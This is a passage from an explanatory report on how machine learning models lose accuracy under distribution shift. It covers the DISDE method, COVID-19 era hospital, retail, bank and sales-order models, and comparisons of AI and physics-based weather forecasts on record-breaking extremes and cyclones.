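Once a model has lost accuracy, its owner needs to know whether the inputs changed or the correct answers did. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method called DISDE that divides the loss between the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an admissions model knows only whether a patient has a minor injury or is breathless:

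| | Minor injury | Breathlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary visits | 80% | 20% |
| Share of crisis visits | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate on ordinary days | 5% | 20% |
| Error rate in the crisis | 5% | 30% |

The overall error rate rises from 8% to 25%, a loss of 17 points. DISDE compares the two periods on a shared mix of patients, which favours types common in both. If *p* and *q* are a type's shares of ordinary and crisis visits, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). Here both types get equal weight. The calculation then changes one thing at a time:

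1. Moving from the ordinary mix to the shared mix, with ordinary error rates, raises the error rate from 8% to 12.5%. These 4.5 points are input shift.
2. Keeping the shared mix but switching to the crisis error rates raises it to 17.5%. These 5 points are relationship shift.
3. Moving from the shared mix to the crisis mix raises it to 25%. These 7.5 points are input shift again.

Input shift accounts for 12 points in total and relationship shift for 5. With dozens of inputs, there are too many types of patient to list, so DISDE trains a second model to distinguish old records from new ones, as the Perth team did. DISDE gives the most weight to records that this model cannot reliably classify as old or new.

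Each part of the loss suggests a different repair. If most of the loss comes from step 1, the old data contain enough of the difficult cases, and reweighting them may be enough. If the loss at step 2 is large, developers can either retrain the model on new records or add a missing input that explains why the answers changed. If the loss at step 3 is large, the model needs records of patients who were rare or absent in its training data, perhaps from other hospitals.

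Cai and colleagues tried these repairs on models that use American census data to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.29 points of the loss to relationship shift and 2.13 to input shift. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which is higher in Maryland and affects employment. Adding it to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without training on Maryland's records. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on people of all ages. Almost all the loss, 17.21 points, came from step 3, and adding older people to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

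Treating one kind of shift as the other can waste effort. One method tested on satellite images trains a network to represent old and new pictures similarly. It cut the accuracy loss from input shift from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss from relationship shift rose from almost nothing to 5.3. Overall accuracy on the new pictures did not improve, probably because the network had discarded differences that mattered to the answer.

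The split does not tell an owner exactly how much accuracy a repair would recover. In the invented example, bringing the error rate for breathless patients back to 20% would cut the crisis error rate by 8 points, not 5, because so many patients in the crisis are breathless. DISDE also needs outcomes from the crisis, which arrive late. It is not valid if the old and new inputs have no overlap, so it could not divide the loss on a 40°C day for a model trained only on cooler days.

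*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data before the outcomes are known. When a plot of models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the original data forms a line, a plot of how often pairs of models agree tends to form a similar line, and measuring agreement requires only the inputs. The method fails when the accuracies don't form a line. It would also miss a shift that changes only the relationship between inputs and correct answers, because two models can keep agreeing about a patient after the correct answer has changed.

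### What theory can promise

Ben-David and colleagues, whom Miller and colleagues credit with the founding work on this kind of guarantee, bounded a model's error in a new domain:

new error ≤ old error + divergence + λ

The proof of the bound uses a reference model, the one whose errors in the two domains have the smallest sum, λ. In the new domain, a model can be wrong only where it disagrees with the reference or where the reference is wrong. The *divergence* is the most that the rate of disagreement between any two models of the chosen type can change from one domain to the other, so disagreement in the new domain is at most disagreement in the old one plus the divergence. In the old domain, two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

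A hospital can estimate the divergence from inputs alone, but it needs outcomes from the new conditions to estimate λ. When no single model predicts well in both periods, λ is large. This happens, for example, when staff admit feverish patients in the first period but send identical patients home in the second.

The bound is also often too loose to use. In the invented example, the old error is 8%, the divergence is 60 points and λ is 33%, so the bound is 101%, while the true error is only 25%. Miller and colleagues point out that such bounds allow accuracy on shifted data to fall anywhere within a wide band, and do not predict the straight-line relationship between old and new accuracy seen in experiments.

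Other theoretical work studies inputs beyond the training range. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero below a threshold and follow a straight line above it. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Far enough in any direction there are no more creases, so the output continues in a straight line. Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that the outputs of trained networks of this kind quickly approach straight lines outside the range of the training data. These networks can therefore extrapolate well if the true relation is straight and the training data are varied enough, but usually not if it curves.

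Suppose an emergency department gets 300 visits on a 30°C day and 320 on a 34°C day, the hottest in its records. A network that has learned this slope would forecast about 350 visits at 40°C, while the decision tree described earlier would stay near 310. If heatstroke makes demand climb steeply above 36°C, both forecasts are too low, and the hospital could not tell from its own records. Engineers who know the shape of the curve can transform the temperature input so that its relation to visits becomes linear. Otherwise the hospital needs records from a hotter city where people respond to 40°C in roughly the same way.

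## What happened to models in use during the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural experiment in how predictive models perform in a crisis. Within a few weeks of March 2020, it changed who came to hospital, what people bought and when they used electricity, while models fitted to earlier records stayed in use. So researchers could compare the same model's results before and after a known date. A hospital whose records go back far enough can ask for the same comparison on any model it is thinking of buying.

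### Splitting the records at the event

A *backtest* runs a model on past data it has not learned from, as if in real time. To test for brittleness, as in the Southampton test, testers fit the model only to records from before a crisis, then score it on held-back records from before and after the crisis began.

Accuracy often declines with time, so a model's score might have fallen even without a crisis. A *placebo test* checks for this by repeating the procedure with a pretend crisis date in a quiet period. If the score falls by 0.03 at the real date and by 0.02 at the pretend one, the crisis probably accounts for about a third of the loss. The comparison is fair only if both tests use similar amounts of training data and similar gaps between training and testing.

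The Southampton score measures only how well a model ranks patients, so the tester should also score calibration. If a crisis doubled every patient's risk, a model could still rank patients correctly while forecasting half the beds the hospital needed. The *Brier score* would reflect this error. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

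A model's precision can rise even as the model gets worse, if more patients need admission. Precision is the share of patients flagged for admission whom staff do admit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flags 75% of patients who need a bed and 20% of those who do not. If 30% of patients need a bed, its precision is 62%. In a crisis, the model still flags 75% of patients who need a bed but wrongly flags 25% of the others. If half of all patients now need a bed, precision rises to 75%. Duckworth and colleagues found that average precision rose at Southampton during the pandemic because staff were admitting a larger share of patients, although the model raised more false alarms among patients who went home.

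They also tracked how much each input contributed to the model's predictions from week to week. Breathing rate and mode of arrival became more important, while the recorded complaint became less important. The hospital's list of complaints had no entry for COVID-19 at first, so staff chose vague ones such as "unwell adult". When the hospital added the entry, a model fitted to older records would have treated it as missing information. In the first weeks of March 2020, patients and procedures were already changing, but the ranking score had not measurably fallen. Tracking the inputs' contributions might therefore give an earlier warning than tracking accuracy, though the team did not test it as an alarm.

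### Hospital models: small losses, and one possible gain

A model that predicts deaths around surgery lost accuracy in the first wave and then recovered without retraining. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, used records of 107,468 patients who had surgery at a Munich university hospital before April 2020. Their boosted-tree model's score for ranking patients by risk was 0.951 on held-back patients from that period, 0.914 on patients from April and May 2020, 0.931 that summer and 0.944 from October. Only 22 patients died in the first-wave group, so chance could explain the drop in ranking. A measure that gives more weight to false alarms fell by about half, from 0.144 to 0.074.

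Retraining seemed to worsen performance. When the team refitted the tree model with first-wave patients included, the new version scored 0.907 on the summer's patients, compared with 0.931 for the old version. A neural network's score fell further, from 0.907 to 0.747. The researchers concluded that retraining too early can harm a model when the change is temporary. But first-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the refitted tree model also did worse than the old one on held-back patients from its own training period, so some of the harm may have come from the refitting itself. A hospital can guard against both problems by comparing the old and new versions on its latest records before switching.

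The University of Michigan's hospital used two models, with very different results. It switched off one of them, Epic's sepsis alert, in April 2020. Across the 24 US hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 1,363 three weeks after it, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The count had barely changed in the first two weeks. An accuracy score would not have shown two problems with these alerts. Even correct alerts can overwhelm nurses, and these prompted a routine designed for bacterial sepsis, which may not suit patients with COVID-19.

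The other model predicts which inpatients will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) fitted it to admissions from 2013 to 2017. Its ranking score was 0.778 for the year from July 2019 and 0.783 for the next year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The earlier year includes the first months of the pandemic, so these scores don't fully separate performance before and during it. But in a month-by-month comparison, the model's ranking was also generally better once the pandemic had begun.

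The team's untested hypothesis was that the task had become easier. Stricter precautions may have cut the number of infections that patients caught in hospital, leaving a larger share of cases that had started elsewhere or were recurrences. Predicting those cases requires identifying only who is susceptible, and not also who will be exposed.

Calibration got worse over the same two years, with the Brier score rising from 0.163 to 0.186. The model's probabilities were already poor. Fewer than 1% of patients developed the infection, so giving every patient the average risk would have scored below 0.01. A hospital could use this model to decide which patients to check first, but not to forecast how many infections to expect.

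Problems with live data harmed the model's ranking more than the passing year did. The score of 0.783 comes from records extracted later from a research database. On the data available at the time, the model scored 0.767. It also failed to run on 10 of 356 days, for reasons that included a faulty data feed. The gap between the two scores is again within chance, but it is a reason to backtest models on data as it arrived, before anyone corrected or completed it.

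Hardly anyone compared a model with its fallback during the pandemic. *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (Epifano, Glass and colleagues, 2023) did. Before seeing the model's answer, intensive care doctors predicted whether each patient would die. In 2021 the doctors and the better of two models were each right about 95% of the time. In 2023 both were right 83% of the time, and nobody had retrained the model. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the study had outcomes for only 21 patients in 2021 and 22 in 2023. One error in 21 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 24%. About 80% of the 2021 patients died, so predicting death for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time.

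### Shops and banks

The most dramatic business example is Instacart, an online grocery service that predicts whether products will be in stock. *The Silent Problem* (Bennett, Balusu and colleagues, 2022), citing an earlier article, reports that its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% when shoppers began stripping shelves. It gives no placebo test and doesn't indicate how long the drop lasted or how well staff would have guessed. The drop does fit a simple relationship shift, since products that had usually been on the shelf at a given hour no longer were.

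Banks reported milder trouble. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes a Bank of England survey from August 2020 in which about 35% of banks said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* reports that the survey covered 26 banks with about 88% of UK bank assets, so 35% is around nine banks. They did not say how much accuracy their models had lost. The likely cause was large movements in economic conditions, such as rising unemployment and payment holidays on mortgages, and banks had to recalibrate their traditional models for the same reason. The survey is therefore no evidence that machine learning suffered more than the methods it might replace.

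### When a promised hit rate fails

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a company wants to predict the payment terms on its orders and has 99 past orders for calibration. For each order, it goes down the model's list of options from the most likely, adding up their probabilities until it reaches the correct one, and records the total as that order's score. The 90th smallest of the 99 scores becomes the threshold. For a new order, the company keeps every option whose running total is no higher than the threshold.

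If the new order comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so 90% of the time it falls within the first 90 and the set contains the right answer. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model needs larger sets. If the mix changes, the 90% rate is no longer guaranteed.

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested this promise on eight fields of sales orders. Lee fitted models to orders from before February 2020, calibrated them on orders from the first months of the pandemic and tested them on orders from after July 2020. The placebo test used 2018 for fitting and the two halves of 2019 for calibration and testing. Each figure is an average over 50 models that differ only in the random choices made during fitting:

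| Field to predict | Hit rate, February–July 2020 | Hit rate after July 2020 | Drop (points) | Drop in placebo test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 0.0 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 0.5 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 2.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 0.6 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
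| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For seven of the eight fields, the drop during the pandemic was at least about six times as large as in the placebo test. For shipping condition it was 143 times as large, and for payment terms the placebo drop rounded to zero. The sales office model lost almost nothing in either period. Ordinary ageing therefore does not seem to explain the large drops, though the placebo models had a shorter training period, so the two tests are not exactly comparable.

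The models for shipping condition and sales group relied most on the order's identification number. Nearly every new order has a number that was not in the training data, so this input should be useless for prediction. That was equally true in 2019, so it is unclear why relying on it did so little harm then. Luck also affected the results. Half of the 50 models for the shipping point kept a hit rate of about 90% or more, but others failed so badly that the average was low.

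In the three worst cases, the models became more confident as their hit rates collapsed, so a user watching for low confidence would have been reassured. Standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift in all eight cases, so they did not help tell the cases apart. A better predictor was the share of a model's total input importance that belonged to its most important input. Across these eight tasks and eight from outside the dataset, a larger share tended to go with a larger drop in performance. Lee suggests looking closely at any model where the share exceeds 40%. That threshold comes from the same eight sales tasks, and it identified only one of the two failures among the outside tasks. It also seems to work only for boosted trees. Still, a buyer can ask a supplier for this figure before a crisis.

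The repairs were only partly successful. One method, which enlarges the sets after misses and shrinks them after hits, raised the hit rates of the three worst models by 48 to 72 points. But the sets for sales group then listed at least 74% of the 459 possible groups, too many to be much help to someone filling in an order. Retraining every quarter raised the hit rate for shipping condition by 19 points and for payment terms by about 16. Only the gain for shipping condition was clearly more than chance, and even that is doubtful after allowing for the number of comparisons. The hit rate for sales group rose from 0% to 2.2% with retraining.

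### Models built for the new disease

Many models that failed in the pandemic were built during it, so their failures don't show how well older models survive a crisis. Wynants and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers and models that predicted outcomes such as death or the need for a ventilator. Bennett and colleagues summarise the review as finding that most models had a high risk of bias, because their data did not represent real patients or because they fitted the quirks of small samples. Roberts and colleagues found a related problem in models that diagnosed COVID-19 from lung scans. Developers had trained them on "Frankenstein" datasets, which combined repackaged collections gathered for other purposes. If the infected patients' scans come from one hospital and the healthy patients' from another, a model can score well by recognising the hospital.

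Knowledge of how epidemics spread helped one forecasting system partly make up for this shortage of data. *CPAS* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) describes a system that forecast COVID-19 admissions for 94 English hospital trusts. It includes a compartmental model, standard in epidemiology, which divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious, in hospital, or recovered or dead. The model calculates each day's new infections by multiplying the number of susceptible people, the number of infectious people and a contact rate that changes over time. The system estimated this rate from Google's data on people's movements. To fit the epidemic curve to each hospital's admissions, it used a Gaussian process, a machine learning method that fits flexible curves and estimates their uncertainty. The system retrained itself every day.

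The developers compared CPAS with each of its two ingredients used alone. The table gives the average error in daily national admissions over the following seven days:

| Date of forecast | CPAS | Gaussian process alone | Compartmental model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2020, before the peak | 14 | 44 | 63 |
| 30 March 2020, at the peak | 46 | 121 | 325 |
| 23 April 2020, after the peak | 25 | 39 | 124 |

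The combination was the most accurate each time, and pure machine learning beat the pure epidemic model. All three made their largest errors at the peak, when hospitals most needed the forecasts. The advantage was less consistent for individual hospitals. Among the five with the most patients, CPAS had the lowest error in 10 of 15 comparisons. The forecasts covered only a week and used new data every morning, so these results do not show that machine learning would beat an epidemic model over several months.

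### How much was lost, and for how long

Hospital models usually lost little ranking accuracy. Ranking scores fell by 0.030 at Southampton and 0.037 at Munich, and the Michigan infection model's score did not fall. Loza and colleagues measured similar losses without any crisis. Failures were larger in alert volumes, stock prediction and some of the sales-order fields. A buyer can therefore expect a modest loss of ranking accuracy from a model like Southampton's, but cannot assume that its probabilities or the workload it creates for staff will stay stable.

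Much less evidence exists on how long the losses lasted. The Southampton and sepsis data both stop in April 2020. Munich's model recovered most of its ranking accuracy within about six months, as the mix of patients moved back towards normal. Retraining helped most where new outcomes arrived quickly and in large numbers. Hospital admissions come in daily, whereas the Munich team had 22 deaths to learn from after two months.

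Published cases may exaggerate the damage, because a fall from 93% to 61% is more newsworthy than a model that kept working. They may also understate it, because companies have little reason to publicise their failures, and the teams behind CPAS and the intensive care model were evaluating their own systems. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have done little to test how well emergency admission models perform as conditions change, so even in this well-studied field nobody knows what share of models failed. The least selective evidence comes from the Bank of England's survey, which reported on every bank that responded, and Lee's test, which reported on every classification task in the dataset. About a third of the banks reported harm to their models, and performance collapsed on three of the eight sales-order tasks.

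## Testing weather forecasts on record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasters can compare AI models with their physics-based fallback every day, because the two run side by side and the outcome is known within days. A single year also provides tens of thousands of record-breaking local measurements. Hospitals depend on these forecasts too, since models of emergency demand need the next day's predicted temperature.

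A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of motion to calculate how it will change. The equations still hold at temperatures a place has never reached, although the model has to approximate clouds and other processes smaller than its grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs a single detailed forecast called HRES and an *ensemble forecast*, a set of 50 forecasts of the same situation whose spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

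An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over a few hours. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that combines decades of observations with a physics-based model, and most still take their starting state from a physics-based system. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast, while newer models such as Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 produce ensembles of forecasts.

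### A test on 162,751 heat records

In the first global test on records, physics-based models forecast better than AI models (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). The researchers divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells, each about 28 km across at the equator. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, the period almost all the AI models were trained on. Any higher temperature in 2020 counted as a heat record. They defined cold and wind records in the same way.

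The year had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many. Each month has its own record, so an unusually warm day in January counts as much as a deadly hot day in July.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). All three AI models also did better than HRES on wind. But HRES beat all three on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time, with the largest advantage in short-range forecasts. The result was the same in 2018.

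The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. The models also tended to err on the same events. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation, and that the equations in HRES let it predict conditions beyond those seen in the past.

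### Why a perfect mean forecast looks too cool

Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) point out that single-forecast AI models learn by minimising squared error. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of all the outcomes that could follow from today's weather, and that mean is less extreme than many of those outcomes.

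Suppose that the possible temperatures for tomorrow follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the local record is 40°C. A perfect mean forecast is 38°C. About 16% of such days break the record, and their average temperature is 41°C, so a tester who looks only at those days will find the forecast 3°C too cool. For a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a record *r*, the average shortfall is

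σ × φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)), where *a* = (*r* − μ)/σ

Here φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and 1 − Φ(*a*) is the area beyond it. In the example, *a* is 1 and the shortfall is 2 × 0.242/0.159, or about 3°C. The same forecast looks 4.7°C too cool on days above 42°C and 6.6°C too cool on days above 44°C. It also never predicts a record, although about one day in six in the example brings one. A flawless mean forecast would therefore show the same pattern that Zhang and colleagues took as evidence of a cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that real data mix many places and weather situations, so the error need not grow this regularly.

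This argument does not explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random draw from the same bell curve, its forecasts would also average 38°C on the days that broke the record, but their scatter would give it a typical error of 3.8°C on those days, compared with 3.2°C for the perfect mean forecast. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the mean of the European Centre's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases in 2022, whereas a random draw would be above it about half the time. Either the HRES forecasts contained information about those records that the ensemble mean lacked, or they shared errors with the data the researchers used to check them.

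### Scores that do not reward crying wolf

A *proper score* is one that a forecaster can expect to do best on by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is an example. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Lower scores are better, and the right-hand side is smallest when *p* equals *q*. In the example, an honest forecaster who says 16% every day averages 0.13, while one who always announces a record averages 0.84.

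The ranking reverses if the tester keeps only the days that broke the record. The honest forecaster now scores 0.71 and the one who always announces a record gets a perfect 0. This is called the *forecaster's dilemma*. A forecaster who knows that only disasters will count has a reason to predict disaster every time. A tester can avoid this by fixing the threshold in advance and scoring the forecasts for every day, whether or not a record was broken.

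Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting events by outcome was a problem and ran two checks. First, they repeated their comparison using only the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily forecasting had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. They also shifted each model's forecasts up and down and counted hits and false alarms at each setting, to correct for forecasts that were merely too mild. HRES again did better. These checks answer much of the objection, though the first leaves out every record that only one of the two models predicted.

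In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used the same statistical procedure to turn each single forecast from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi into a range of probabilities. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the AI forecasts then often contained more information about extremes than the HRES forecasts did. The procedure fits each model to the same data it is scored on, so a forecaster correcting tomorrow's forecasts might not get the full benefit.

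### AI ensembles in the heat of 2022

Comparing ensembles avoids having to interpret a single number. Wessel and colleagues scored two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast), and the European physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also scored a corrected version of the physics ensemble, because weather services rarely issue raw output. The correction adjusts the ensemble's mean and spread based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

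| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, 72 hours ahead | Records hotter than every member | Records that occurred for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| Physics, raw | (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 to 120 hours ahead. The choice of score matters. The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles, but partly because it forecast about 40% more records than occurred. Those false alarms worsen its Brier score but don't affect its share of missed records.

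One of the records was set on 19 July 2022, the day that heat caused both data centres at Guy's and St Thomas' to fail. In the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member of the raw physics ensemble was too cool for London, while the AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to what occurred. For Brussels, the AI ensembles' first forecasts were too hot and their later forecasts corrected this, while the physics ensemble was too cool throughout.

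Some of these records may not have been new to the AI models. Wessel and colleagues measured records against 1979–2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the archived 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. A 2022 temperature could therefore break the 1979–2017 record and still be lower than a 2019 temperature in the model's training data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed that gap by defining records relative to 1979–2021. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble on heat, cold and wind in 2022, from two to ten days ahead and on a coarser grid. Their main score adds up the Brier scores for the forecast chance of passing each threshold above the record, such as 40°C, 40.1°C and 40.2°C. It therefore measures how well a forecast predicts both whether a record will be broken and how extreme the new record will be.

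Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles were 18% to 34% better than physics-based forecasts on heat records and 34% to 41% better on cold records. At ten days, those gains shrank to 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. On wind records, three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Two of those three were also about 5% worse than the physics-based forecasts on the strongest wind records at ten days.

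The team also examined records broken by large margins, measured in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes from year to year. For heat more than two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI advantage in two-day forecasts grew to between 55% and 62%. This seems to contradict the idea of a cap, but the evidence is weak because only 28 combinations of place and time were that extreme, and neighbouring ones may belong to the same heatwave.

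Much of the advantage also came from fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. At the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat came from cases in which no record fell, compared with 54% to 58% for the other three AI ensembles. On the 28 most extreme cases, WeatherNext 2's full range of forecasts was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. Extreme cold showed the opposite pattern, with WeatherNext 2's error about half that of the physics ensemble on the records that fell. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but a hospital that mainly fears being caught unprepared should also look at how a model did on the records that occurred, although this figure alone favours models that overpredict.

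### Which data count as the truth

Most of these grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers check forecasts against an estimate of what happened. One estimate, ERA5, comes from an older version of the European Centre's model with a grid spacing of about 31 km. The other, the HRES analysis, is the starting state of each HRES forecast and comes from a newer version with a spacing of about 9 km. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

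In their main test, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, a common practice meant to avoid penalising a model for differences between the two datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and checked every model against both. The table gives the typical error two days ahead on the records that appear in ERA5:

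| Model | Heat, checked against ERA5 | Heat, checked against HRES analysis | Wind, checked against ERA5 | Wind, checked against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES goes from last place to first when the reference changes, even though the forecasts and selected events stay the same. The reversal persists in cases where both HRES and an AI model had predicted a record, so the check that Zhang and colleagues used against the forecaster's dilemma does not protect against this reversal. They also found that HRES outperformed versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather when tested against the HRES analysis, but that reference favours HRES.

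HRES's lead on wind is better supported, because HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records against both references. But when a comparison included only the wind records that both HRES and an AI model had predicted, the AI model was more accurate against ERA5.

The measured performance of the AI ensembles also depends on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues found that the operational AI ensembles clearly beat physics-based forecasts when checked against the HRES analysis, on which their developers had fine-tuned them. When checked against ERA5, they did worse than physics-based forecasts on heat records 72 hours ahead but better at 84 hours. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did well against ERA5 but badly against the HRES analysis.

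Measurements from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check, although both reference datasets also draw on such observations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. This is the best evidence that AI ensembles were ahead on record heat in 2022. All the systems still missed many records at individual stations, partly because a forecast for a whole grid cell smooths out local peaks. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

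### What happens when the training data contain no strong storms

A new record in London may resemble weather from Madrid that is already in a model's training data. A stricter test of extrapolation removes a whole type of event from that data. Scher and Messori (2019) ran such a test in *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems*, using the Lorenz system, three equations that produce simple but chaotic behaviour. A neural network trained on all the states the system passes through reproduced them almost perfectly. When the researchers removed a region of states from the training data, the network did very badly in that region.

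Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, carried out the same kind of experiment on real weather. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and measured the strength of a tropical cyclone by its central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. The steps were:

1. Train one version on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.
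2. Train another without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 or above and a quarter of the data.
3. Train a control version with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong cyclones kept.
4. Repeat each training five times from different random starting points.
5. Test every version on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

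The full and control versions forecast the cyclones fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Averaging over possible outcomes cannot explain the difference, because the control version learned in the same way from the same amount of data.

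The version trained without strong cyclones matched the others on everyday global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the Category 5 storms, so a buyer comparing average scores would not have seen the problem.

The team then removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in the ocean whose strong cyclones had been removed, and the version without Pacific examples matched the full model on 3 of 13 storms there. FourCastNet had apparently transferred what it learned from one ocean to the other. Storms outside the tropics did not help, although many had pressures below 988 hectopascals. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water, so the relation between pressure and wind differs.

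Transfer between regions may also explain GraphCast's surprising success in forecasting the Dubai rainfall of 16 April 2024. Dubai Airport received 144 mm that day, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. In ERA5, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that GraphCast had forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right but forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead.

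GraphCast's training data included many storms of the same type as the Dubai storm that brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers call learning from such storms *translocation*. They found that distant regions influenced GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai even six hours ahead, which is consistent with translocation but does not prove it. They did not test it by retraining GraphCast without those storms because that would have been very expensive. GraphCast did poorly on the hemisphere's heaviest storms of this type, for which it had fewer comparable examples to learn from. The European Centre's physics model also forecast the Dubai rain fairly accurately.

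The same caution applies to a hospital that borrows heatwave records from a hotter city. If people there have air conditioning and the hospital's own patients do not, matching temperatures may be as misleading as matching pressures were for different kinds of storm.

### Knowing where a storm will go but not how strong it will be

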